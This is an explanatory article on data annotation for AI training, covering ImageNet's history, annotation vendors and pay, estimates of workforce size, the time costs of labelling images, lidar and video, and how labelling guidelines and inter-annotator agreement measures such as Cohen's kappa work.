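# Data annotation work for training AI: the tasks, the pay, and the argument from edge cases

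## What data annotation is and who does it

Data annotation is the work of adding information to data for an AI system to learn from. The data may be photographs, recordings, sensor readings or text. Annotators may assign a category, outline an object, give a rating, or write a whole answer for the system to imitate. They form a large paid workforce and mostly work for companies other than the ones that build the systems. The work is also called data labelling or AI training. "Data work" is a broader term that also covers collecting data and moderating social media posts.

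Suppose a clothing shop wants software that finds shirts in photographs. It collects 10,000 photographs and pays people to tag each one "shirt" or "no shirt". Each tag is a label, the person who attaches it is an annotator, and the tagged photographs are the training data. The software is a model, a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and estimates the chance, as a number between 0 and 1, that the photograph contains a shirt. The estimate depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. Say the model gives 0.3 for a photograph tagged "shirt". The training procedure calculates which direction to move each parameter to bring that output nearer to 1, and moves each one slightly. After many thousands of such corrections, the estimates agree with most of the labels. The developer then tests the model on labelled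 photographs kept out of training, because a model can do well on the photographs it was trained on and badly on new ones.

The model learns what a shirt is only from the photographs and their tags, so it needs thousands of examples where a person would need a few, and the tags must be consistent. If one annotator tags a shirt's reflection in a mirror and another leaves it out, their labels push the model's parameters in opposite directions.

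Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a partial exception. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that these models first train on a mass of unlabelled text. Annotators then supply examples of good answers and, after that, rank the model's answers.

### ImageNet and Mechanical Turk

The present industry owes much to a collection of photographs called ImageNet. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, suspected that image-recognition programs needed millions of labelled pictures instead of tens of thousands, according to the journalist Josh Dzieza's report on annotators, *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023). Li's group took its list of subjects from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning and holds about 80,000 noun concepts, and aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them. Search engines supplied more than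 10,000 candidates per concept, but only about a tenth showed the right thing, according to *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), so people had to check every candidate.

The group first tried having undergraduates label the pictures. In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, Li and Deng (2017) calculate that checking 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 concepts, with three people per picture and each person checking two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds. That is 19 years nonstop, or more than 80 years of full-time work. The second idea was to have algorithms do part of the labelling. Li and Deng objected that a machine-made dataset can only match the best algorithms of its time, while a human-made one can go beyond them.

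Mechanical Turk rescued the ImageNet project. Amazon had opened the website in 2005, and anyone can use it to post small tasks or do them for a small payment. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled pictures for ImageNet. A worker saw a set of candidate pictures, a definition of, say, "Burmese cat" and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that contained one. Some workers ignored the instructions, and others followed them but still disagreed. For example, six people who looked for Burmese cats in the same pictures gave different answers.

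Deng and his colleagues dealt with this by having workers vote on each picture. For each concept, they had at least ten workers judge a first sample of pictures, then used those votes to calculate how likely a picture was to match the concept for a given tally. Two yeses and no noes meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. They then showed each remaining picture to as many workers as it took to reach a set level of confidence. When a separate group of people checked 80 of the categories, 99.7 percent of the pictures were right.

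By the time of the 2009 paper, ImageNet held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and it later grew to 15 million pictures. From 2010, researchers competed every year to write programs that classified them. Neural networks had been out of fashion, but they became central to the field again after the 2012 contest. The best programs' error rate (how often the right category was missing from a program's five guesses) fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who took the test himself, had an error rate of 5.1 percent.

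That last comparison bears on Li and Deng's case against machine labelling, which applies only where people label better than the best available algorithm. Within a decade, it was no longer obvious that people did so on ImageNet's own test. The comparison is a little unfair to people, though, because Karpathy had to choose among a long list of categories, many of them unfamiliar, while the Mechanical Turk workers only had to say whether one named thing was in the picture.

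### From developer to annotator

Companies now sell what Li's group improvised. An AI developer orders labels from a vendor, and the vendor hires or contracts the annotators. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, searched public sources for links between developers and vendors. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* identifies at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 that work for Amazon. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their annotators may live elsewhere.

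Some workers reach a company's task site only through a vendor. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers must join Microsoft's site for small tasks, the Universal Human Relevance System, through a vendor such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handles registration and payment. One Egyptian worker said the money went from Microsoft's site to Clickworker, which held it for 39 days, then to PayPal, then to a card.

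Vendors take roughly three forms. The most traditional is the outsourcing firm, which has an office much like a call centre's, human supervisors and staff on contracts that are often short. Examples include CloudFactory, in Kenya and Nepal, and Sama, which has employed large numbers of people in Nairobi. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 major data-work firms, with mainly North American and European clients, across 43 of Africa's 55 countries.

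Crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker have no office and hardly any entry requirements. Software does most of the managing. Workers register as independent contractors and are paid by the task, provided the client accepts the result.

Managed platforms lie in between. The vendor Scale AI has recruited much of its workforce through one called Remotasks. Anyone may apply, but applicants must pass exams and training courses before they get paid tasks, and the company monitors their performance afterwards. Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025, also runs Outlier, which recruits people with specialist knowledge. DataAnnotation.tech works similarly, and Privacy International names the vendor Surge AI as its alleged parent company.

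The boundaries between these forms are unclear. Dzieza puts Scale AI in the middle group, while Silva classes it as crowdwork. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, while *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research institute Aapti wrote for Germany's development agency GIZ, classes it as a labour platform. For annotators, the practical difference is whether they have a supervisor to ask and a contract that lasts beyond the current task.

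### Secrecy

Developers want annotation work kept secret. People in the industry told Dzieza this is because annotation reveals too much about systems still under development and takes so many workers that leaks are hard to prevent. A rival who saw the instructions for a labelling project could often guess what the finished product was meant to do.

Non-disclosure agreements are one way to prevent leaks, though GIZ finds that they also keep workers from reporting harm. Code names are another, and Remotasks projects had names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. Splitting the work into small tasks is probably the most effective measure. One annotator listens to snippets of distorted speech and decides whether a person or a robot is talking. Another uploads selfies, first with a blank face, then with a grin, then in a motorcycle helmet. Neither can tell from the task what the client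 is building, so they have little to give away.

Annotators often do not know who the vendor is either. In 2023 neither Remotasks' website nor Scale AI's mentioned the other, and most of the annotators Dzieza interviewed did not know of the connection. Scale AI told him it used a separate name to protect client confidentiality. Sometimes the client can be identified anyway. A woman in Texas who spent her days talking to a chatbot under the project name Dolphin later found out that it was Sparrow, made by Google DeepMind. A Kenyan student had worked from instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably been training ChatGPT.

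In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models, so Silva thinks her list of vendors is probably incomplete.

### How many annotators there are

Nobody has a good count of data annotators, and the most widely repeated figure is a mistake. Deccan Herald's *AI's hidden workers are stuck in dead-end jobs* (2024) puts the number of people who annotate images, text and audio at 150 to 430 million and credits the World Bank. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives the same range for "data laborers". In August 2026, Democracy Now! broadcast a film trailer in which Milagros Miceli, one of the best-known researchers on this workforce, repeats the figure.

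The source is the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, in which Datta and Chen (2023) and their team tried to count online gig workers of every kind. Their definition includes software developers, logo designers, translators, bookkeepers and legal consultants, and it lists image tagging as one example of a "microtask". *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) correctly described the scope as freelancing plus micro-tasking soon after the report was published, but the misreading persists.

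Even as counts of gig workers, the two ends of the range measure different things. The lower one, 154 million, is an estimate of how many people have registered on online gig platforms. The World Bank team added up the accounts, using a statistical model for the roughly 40 percent of platforms that published no figure, and divided by 1.83, the average number of platforms per worker. Many people who register never do any work; the team puts the number of active workers at 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another.

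The upper end, 435 million, is based on an online survey in which researchers asked 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries whether they had done any short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past twelve months. The researchers scaled the answers up to whole regions and added 22 million people for North America from older research. A check against labour-force data for Vietnam and the Philippines suggested that the survey method had overestimated the number of workers there by a factor of more than four.

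Narrower figures exist, each with its own catch:

- For the United States, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people had earnings from annotation in 2024, besides 9,000 full-time jobs in the industry. This is a count of heads, so someone who graded answers for one weekend weighs as much as someone who does it every day. It is also an extrapolation from Scale AI's data, in a study that Oxford Economics compiled on Scale AI's behalf.
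- For India, Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* cites the industry body NASSCOM, which expected up to 1 million full-time and part-time annotators by 2030. That is a forecast. The article's estimate for the time of writing was 50,000 freelancers on platforms.
- Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, but they take on many kinds of small task besides annotation.

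The only worldwide estimate Dzieza found of the number of annotators was an order-of-magnitude figure of "millions" in a Google Research paper. GIZ uses the same word. The national figures make this believable if it means a few million people, most of them part-time, but they don't support a figure in the hundreds of millions.

Two surveys give better evidence of who some of these people are, and show that they have more schooling than the simplest tasks would suggest. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 American annotators on Outlier and found that 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. Fifty-eight percent were women, and nearly all had other work, studies or duties. Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptian platform workers and found that 70 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. The Egyptians were younger than the Americans, three-quarters were men,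 and about the same share depended on platform earnings to pay their bills. Neither survey covers the staff of outsourcing firms.

### The main kinds of work

Most annotation jobs consist of one or more of these:

- Marking: drawing boxes or outlines to show where something is, such as a motorcycle in a laser scan of a street.
- Classifying: choosing a category for a whole item, such as the emotion in a video or the type of purchase behind a card payment.
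- Rating: judging which of two or more chatbot answers is better.
- Writing: composing questions and answers, sometimes whole essays or poems, for a chatbot to learn from.
- Checking: looking over what a machine or another annotator has produced, such as an automatic security camera's alert before the alarm sounds.

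## Marking objects in images, video and laser scans

Labels range from one word for a whole photograph to boxes that follow every car through a video. Labeling a picture can take less than a second or more than an hour, depending on the detail required. Most published times come from papers about public datasets, and the older papers describe work done entirely by hand. In newer projects, annotators often start from a pre-label, which a model proposes and a person accepts, corrects or rejects.

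### Categories and boxes

The cheapest visual label is a category for the whole image. The annotator answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a bicycle?" Li and Deng allowed half a second per picture in their estimate for ImageNet.

Labeling takes longer when there are many categories. COCO, a well-known collection of 328,000 everyday photographs, has 91 categories. To avoid asking 91 questions about each picture, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) sorted them into 11 groups. A worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and horses all at once, while one who saw a dog dragged a dog icon onto it. Eight workers looked at every photograph, and this stage took about 20,000 hours in total, or about 27 seconds per worker per photograph.

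A category identifies what is in a picture but not where it is or how many there are. Drawing a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains an object, around each object adds both. Annotators traditionally draw a box by clicking where one corner should be, dragging to the opposite corner and adjusting the sides. The corners usually lie outside the object, such as in the space beside a dog's ears, so the first attempt rarely fits. For the ImageNet contest, drawing a box took 25.5 seconds, and checking it and looking for further objects took another 17 seconds.

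In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), annotators instead clicked on the object's topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost points, and software drew the rectangle through them. Each box took 7 seconds, and models trained on these boxes did just as well. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 7.4 seconds per box for a far larger collection, most of it made with this method.

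Drawing around objects is easier than finding them all, and annotators' most common mistake is missing objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators searched each picture in three rounds for anything overlooked so far, and at least 11 voted on what each object was. They found 40 percent more objects than the original labels included in the COCO pictures they redid, and 60 percent more in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Some of the gap exists because the rules told the original annotators not to label certain regions or crowds. Most of the missing objects were also small or hard to recognise. In COCO, the number of missing boxes fell from 16,219 to 2,685 when the group counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose category was clear. Only 254 boxes had the wrong category.

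### Comparing two outlines

Two people almost never draw exactly the same box. The usual measure of how well two outlines agree is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap.

Suppose the correct box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, an area of 6,000 pixels. An annotator draws a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share an area 90 pixels wide and 60 high, or 5,400 pixels. Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 5,400 = 6,600 pixels, counting the shared part once. The IoU is 5,400 ÷ 6,600, or about 0.82. That would have been too low for the Open Images entrance test, where trainees needed an IoU above 0.84 at no more than 20 seconds per box.

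The same error lowers the IoU far more for a small object. If the car is distant and its box measures 20 by 12 pixels, a 10-pixel shift leaves the two boxes sharing 120 of the 360 pixels they cover together, and the IoU drops to 0.33.

### Body keypoints

Annotators use keypoints to show a model a person's posture, because a box around the person is much the same whether they are walking or about to fall over. Keypoints are dots that the annotator drags onto the joints and a few points on the face, 17 in total in COCO's format. Victor, one of the Kenyan annotators Dzieza interviewed, once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds.

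*IMPose* (2026) measures how much time pre-labels save on this task. Eight experienced annotators corrected poses in six video clips, using three methods. Fixing a model's proposals frame by frame took them about 14 seconds per frame for each person in the video. A tool that readjusted the whole pose after each correction cut this to 11 seconds, and software that also carried corrections forward into later frames cut it to 3 or 4.

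The tool's developers also used it to add about 188,000 labelled figures to an existing dataset, with 3.5 million changes in 100 hours of human work. That is nearly ten changes a second, so the software must have made most of them.

How much time a pre-label saves depends on how often it is right. In *Whole-Body Human Pose Estimation in the Wild* (2020), a model placed the keypoints on faces and hands, and annotators had to correct 6 percent of the face points and 28 percent of the hand points. Labelling time still fell by about 89 percent.

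### Outlines and full-image masks

A box around a bicycle also contains much of the background. To separate the two, an annotator clicks points around the object's edge, and the software joins them into a polygon. This took COCO's workers about 79 seconds per object, or about 55,000 hours for 2.5 million objects, nearly twice as long as finding and categorising them. Only about one worker in three passed the training task. Three to five other workers then judged each outline.

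Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov (2021), in *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation*, tested whether models need all this detail. They replaced the outline with a box and ten random points inside it, each of which an annotator labels "object" or "background". At 0.9 seconds per point, the box and points together take 16 seconds. On COCO, a model trained this way to outline objects reached 97 percent of the score of one trained on full outlines, compared with 85 percent for the best method using boxes alone. The extra minute spent drawing a polygon therefore improved the score very little. Cheng and colleagues derived the point labels for these tests from existing outlines, but deliberately making 5 percent of them wrong barely lowered the score.

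A full-image mask gives every pixel a category, so it can cover things that have no outline to draw a box around, such as road or sky. The standard example from street scenes is Cityscapes, described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). Its annotators marked the most distant things first and laid nearer ones on top, so they never had to trace the same edge twice. One image took more than an hour and a half, including checks. When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96 percent of the pixels.

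For another 20,000 images, annotators had under seven minutes per image and drew rough polygons that stayed inside each object. Of the pixels they labelled, 97 percent had the same category as in the careful version. But the rough polygons covered only about two-thirds of each image and left out the pixels near the edges of objects. Most of the extra 83 minutes spent on each careful version went on these edge pixels, from which a model has to learn where the road ends and the pavement begins.

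Models can now propose masks too. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, a Meta model that turns a click into an outline. As SAM improved, annotators' average time per object fell from 34 to 14 seconds. The researchers then had the model fill in the objects it detected with high confidence and had people add the rest. The average rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder. Time per label can therefore rise when a model takes over more of the labeling.

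Checking also takes time. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019), people took about 4 seconds to decide that a proposed mask needed no correction. This is one reason Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of such tools, warns against assuming that time falls as much as the number of clicks. Measured time savings vary widely. Sporring cites a physician who outlined hearts in 933 CT scans and eventually took 122 seconds per heart with a model's help, against 421 by hand. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), AI tools cut an annotator's time per kitchen object only from 50.5 to 37.5 seconds, and the outlines matched the published ones about equally well either way (IoU of about 0.90).

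### Boxes in laser scans

A self-driving car needs accurate distances to brake in time, but in a photograph a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Many self-driving cars therefore carry lidar, which sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the reflections, producing a cloud of points in space. A box drawn around an object in this cloud gives the model the object's position, true size and heading.

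*Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators fit a 3D box around an object in a laser scan. They first sketch a rough box around the object's points, then view the scan from three directions and adjust the sides. The software projects the box onto a camera picture so they can check it by eye. Each box consists of nine numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and three for its rotation. Sixteen annotators and four checkers worked for about eight months on 170,000 frames.

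Few published sources report how long it takes to label a single box. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) calculates about 114 seconds per object for one older collection of indoor scenes. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), annotators marked parts such as the left rear wheel in an ordinary photograph, and software calculated the box. The process took about 70 seconds per vehicle. Much faster figures are suspect. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) cites a tool that let people label 40 objects a minute, but even the best annotator's boxes had an overlap score (IoU) of only about 0.2 out of 1.

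Part of the difficulty is that small errors in each dimension multiply. If a box is shifted by a tenth of its length, a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height, it shares 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, of its volume with the correct one, and the IoU is only 0.57. The points can also be sparse. Annotators for *4DLidarOpen* (2026), a driving dataset, boxed objects in the car's own lane that had as few as five points, so they had to guess where the rest of the object was. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) tested hand-drawn boxes against a vehicle of known size and position. The boxes scored almost 100 out of 100 when the required IoU was 0.5, but 68 when it was 0.7.

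Movement causes another error, even for careful annotators. A lidar scan takes time, so the laser may hit a passing car slightly before or after the moment the box is supposed to show. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels a metre in a twentieth of a second. According to *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators usually fit the box to the points, which puts the box in the wrong place, and standard driving datasets contain such errors.

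### Following objects through video

In video, the annotator also has to give each object an identity number and keep it the same from frame to frame. The model can then learn how objects move, and that a cyclist who comes out from behind a van is the same one who went behind it.

An old shortcut is to draw boxes in a few frames and have software fill in the frames between, assuming steady motion. Most of the labels in one widely used pedestrian dataset were made this way, and Cordts and colleagues judged them significantly worse for it, since people do not walk that steadily. Newer tools use the content of the images instead. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that outlining an object separately in every frame took 37.8 seconds per frame, even with SAM's help, and that the time fell to 4.5 seconds once a model carried the outline forward and people only corrected it. But labels drafted by a model do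 not always save time. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which they made video work 40 percent slower but yielded 9 percent more objects.

Annotators can avoid most of the repetition in marking stationary objects by labelling the three-dimensional scene once instead of labelling every frame. Annotators for *KITTI-360* (2021) needed about three hours to label a stretch of street that appears in some 240 frames, or 45 seconds per frame.

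### A clip that took eight hours

Joe, a Kenyan annotator in Dzieza's report, labelled footage for self-driving cars. He had to mark every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in each frame and from every camera angle. A clip lasting several seconds took him eight hours and earned him about $10, or $1.25 an hour.

Dzieza does not give the number of frames, cameras or objects, but figures from public datasets show how a few seconds of footage can take a working day to label. Suppose the clip lasts five seconds. With labels for ten moments per second and pictures from four cameras, as in 4DLidarOpen, it would contain 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 pictures. The street scenes in Cityscapes contain an average of 7 people and 12 vehicles. At that density, Joe would have 200 × 19 = 3,800 boxes to draw. The Open Images annotators took 7.4 seconds per box, and at that speed the work would take him 7.8 hours. He would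 earn about a quarter of a cent per box.

A quiet road would need far fewer boxes, and outlines would take far longer to draw than boxes. The amount of work depends on the number of frames multiplied by the number of cameras and the number of objects in each image, so doubling any one of these doubles the work.

Tools that carry corrections forward mainly reduce the number of frames an annotator has to correct by hand. The one in *IMPose* is set up for a correction every tenth frame, which would cut Joe's 3,800 boxes to 380, though Joe would still have to look through the other frames. It works less well when something disappears from view. After long absences, averaging 65 frames, the tool put only 4 percent of body keypoints back in the right place, so an annotator would have to place nearly all of them again.

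## Labelling guidelines and agreement between annotators

Developers write guidelines that tell annotators which label each kind of item gets. They try to settle in advance questions such as whether a cartoon of a shoe counts as a shoe. If it doesn't, the client has to throw away the label for a cartoon shoe, even if the annotator fitted the box perfectly. Guidelines tend to get longer as a project goes on, and people who have read them still disagree.

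### A 43-page guide to clothing

In early 2023 Dzieza signed up for Remotasks and took a course code-named GFD Chunking, which taught annotators to label clothes in social media photos. The main rule was to label items that are real and that real people can wear. The examples to label included an advertisement for Air Jordan shoes, someone in a Kylo Ren helmet, and mannequins in dresses. The examples to leave out included C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and a cartoon shoe with eyeballs. Dzieza felt confident and went on to the test.

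One question showed a magazine with photographs of women in dresses, and the right answer was to label the dresses. Dzieza left them out because he reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph. But the pixels of a printed dress can be almost the same as those of a dress in front of the camera, so annotators have to treat the two alike.

The next image showed a woman taking a selfie in front of a full-length mirror. A person would count one blouse and one pair of shorts, but the rule required labels on the reflections too. If half the annotators label reflected blouses and half do not, the model's output for them settles near 0.5, and the software finds some reflected blouses and misses others for no visible reason. A rule against labelling reflections would be just as consistent, but the model would also have to learn to recognise mirrors.

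By contrast, most people asked to point out the shoes in a picture would include the cartoon shoe, but annotators had to leave it out. A model can learn this exclusion fairly easily, since drawings usually look different from photographs, but only if annotators apply it every time.

The guidelines counted leggings but not tights. Dzieza gives no reason for the distinction, which may have come from the client's product categories. It makes both annotation and training harder, because the two garments look so alike that the model has to tell them apart by small clues, such as how sheer the fabric is. A few wrong labels can easily obscure those clues.

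By the time Dzieza reached the paid work, the instructions filled 43 printed pages. Annotators had to label shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armour. They were not to label towels, even when someone was wearing one, or open suitcases full of clothes. Some of these rules conflict. The main rule was to label real, wearable clothes, which includes the clothes in a suitcase, and a plastic suit of armour at a fancy-dress party is both a costume and armour.

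### Why the rules multiply

A former Scale AI employee told Dzieza that the rules start out relatively simple. Then the client gets the first thousand images back, notices something it had not considered, and its engineers start arguing. The vendor passes the outcome on to annotators as another rule.

Better preparation helps with this, but only up to a point. Scale AI's *Writing Instructions* advises clients to look through a representative sample of their data and note the tricky cases before they write anything. But if one image in a thousand contains a certain kind of problem, a sample of 500 images has a 61 percent chance of including no examples, while a full set of 100,000 will contain about 100. The client will probably discover the problem only after annotators have dealt with it in several different ways.

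The image-labelling guidelines of CAM2, a computer-vision project at Purdue University, also require labels on objects in mirrors and in photorealistic pictures and posters, but not in cartoon ones. This suggests that the clothing client's rules on mirrors and magazines were not a whim. CAM2's guidelines also count pedalos as boats but exclude jet skis.

Machine-learning programs can tolerate some labelling mistakes, so Dzieza's claim that they need "perfect consistency" is too strong. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately made 5 percent of their point labels wrong, the model's score barely fell. Scattered mistakes like these partly cancel out over many examples. Guidelines matter most for preventing disagreements like the one about mirrors, which don't cancel out because they affect the same kind of object every time.

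Developers who want to combine or compare datasets also need to know which rules the annotators followed. *nuScenes* (2020) describes a well-known driving dataset that was published with its annotator instructions to help standardise labels across the industry.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between instructions written as rules and instructions written as standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because it fixes in advance what counts as a violation. A ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because whoever applies it has to decide what is excessive. Rules take more work to write, but two people applying the same standard may reach different conclusions.

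*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) applies the distinction between rules and standards to annotation, using Facebook as an example. Facebook's public Community Standards contain broad terms such as "glorifying violence", while its unpublished implementation instructions specify exactly what moderators should do with particular kinds of graphic image. In theory, rules are useful when the same sort of case recurs, because whoever writes the rule has to think it through only once. Standards suit cases that are rare or vary a lot.

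The clothing guide consists almost entirely of rules. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a public manual for the people who rate its search results, relies mostly on standards, even though at 182 pages it is more than four times as long. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, puts the number of raters at about 16,000, all employed by outside vendors, and describes their two main ratings. One is for the quality of a web page, from Lowest to Highest, and the other is for how well a result meets the searcher's needs, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets.

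Google tells raters to set aside their personal opinions, use their "best judgment" and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. It explains this largely through examples. Almost nobody who searches for "hot dog" wants to read about an overheated dog, so a result about one fails even though it matches the words. For "apple", most American users mean the computer company, many mean the fruit and very few mean a city called Apple, but raters have no formula for separating "many" from "very few".

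A fixed list of meanings would also go out of date and miss local ones. People who searched for "George Bush" in 1994 wanted a different president from those who searched in 2004. In Austin, Texas, "verbena" may refer to a restaurant, but almost everywhere else it is just a plant. A standard covers these cases in one sentence, if raters know their own region.

Google uses firm rules where judgement would only add noise. Raters must turn off ad blockers and assume that interactive results work, even though they see only a screenshot. They must not mark down a weather forecast because it went out of date while the task was in the queue.

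Google can tolerate some disagreement between raters because of how it uses their ratings. A single rating cannot move a page up or down. Google combines ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for a whole set of searches. Rijo reports that a Google executive estimated in court that removing Wikipedia entirely would lower this score by about half a point. If a rater scores everything a little too high, the results before and after a change to the search engine benefit equally, so Google can still compare them. A rater's scoring habits matter more when Google uses the ratings for its other purpose, as examples to train its systems.

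Guidelines sometimes get shorter. Google's search quality rater guidelines went from 175 pages in 2020 to 172 in 2021 and 167 in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). They grew from 170 to 181 pages in January 2025, when Google added definitions of new kinds of spam and of generative AI, but that was only 20 pages more than the 2013 edition.

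### An experiment with wheelchair access

Laux and colleagues tested whether rules or standards produce better labels. They recruited 307 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed each of them the same 100 photographs of building entrances. The task was to decide whether a person in a wheelchair could enter without meeting a barrier. Each participant received one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

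- Rules: the entrance must have no steps, though a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres is acceptable, and any ramp must be easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail.
- Incomplete rules: the same, but with a "small" doorstep instead of 2 centimetres and no mention of a handrail.
- A standard: wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.

For each of the three kinds of instruction, some participants received only the base pay, and the rest could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. This made six groups in all.

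| Group | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Standard | 74.9% |
| All with bonus | 80.1% |
| All without bonus | 78.2% |
| Rules and bonus together | 86.7% |

People given rules scored 10.7 percentage points higher than those given the standard, which the paper reports as a 14 percent increase over the baseline of 74.9. The bonus added just under 2 points, which the introduction gives as a 3 percent increase, and its effect was statistically significant only among people who also had the full rules. The abstract gives 87.5 percent for the best group, but the introduction and results section give 86.7.

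The rules improved accuracy but slowed people down. Those with rules needed 2.95 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 for those with the standard. The group with both rules and a bonus took longest, at 3.4 seconds, about a third more than the fastest group. On a set of 100,000 images, the rules would add less than 11 hours of work and correct about 10,700 labels. That excludes the time spent writing the rules, which the researchers did not measure, but a developer pays for that only once. In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), Laux and co-authors argue that developers therefore have an economic reason to invest in clearer instructions.

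The bonus results are harder to interpret because one passage gives the base pay as £4.50 for a session that lasted under five minutes on average, and another gives it as £4.50 an hour. Either way, the £3 bonus was large, but it raised accuracy very little. A bonus cannot help people follow the handrail rule if they do not know about it.

One objection to the main result is that a researcher decided which entrances were barrier-free using rules that only one group received, so that group had the criteria used to mark its answers. Laux and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that the rules come from German building codes, that varied interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that people with the rules still made mistakes.

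The details suggest that the objection is partly right. Incomplete rules did hardly better than the standard, so most of the benefit must have come from the specifics they left out. The gain was also concentrated on entrances that had a barrier, where accuracy rose from 60 percent with the standard to 76 percent with the rules. That category includes ramps without handrails, which many people would reasonably think a wheelchair could get up. The experiment therefore shows that rules help annotators reproduce the client's categories, but not that the rules describe more accurately where a wheelchair can go. A client buying labels usually wants its categories reproduced, but its customers may care whether a wheelchair can get in.

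### When more instructions put people off

An older study seems to contradict Laux's result. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) wrote eight versions of one Mechanical Turk task. Seven each followed one piece of standard advice, such as using bullet points or giving examples, and the eighth followed none. None of the seven produced significantly more accurate results than the eighth.

But only 15 people did each version, so the difference in accuracy had to reach 32 percentage points to count as significant. The version that specified which tools to use came close, with a difference of 30. A difference of 11 points, like the one Laux and colleagues found, would not have counted as significant.

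The one large effect Wu and Quinn found was that the share of people who took on a task after seeing it fell by 45 points when the instructions explained how the client would decide whether to accept the work. That explanation made the instructions about twice as long as the others, at 199 words, and the length was probably the reason for the drop. Annotators need to know the criteria but tend to skip tasks that spell them out. Of 135 real tasks that Wu and Quinn sampled from the site, 81 percent clearly explained what the answers should contain, but 77 percent did not explain what would get an answer rejected and leave the worker unpaid.

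### Measuring agreement

Developers often have two people label the same items to find out whether a guideline works. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but that can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who say "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the items.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben each look at 100 images and decide whether they contain a shirt:

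| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana: no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 images, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Each of them says "yes" to 80 percent of the images. If they had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, both would have said "yes" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the images and "no" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. That makes 68 percent agreement by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

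κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben's kappa was a little over a third, which is much less impressive than 80 percent agreement sounds.

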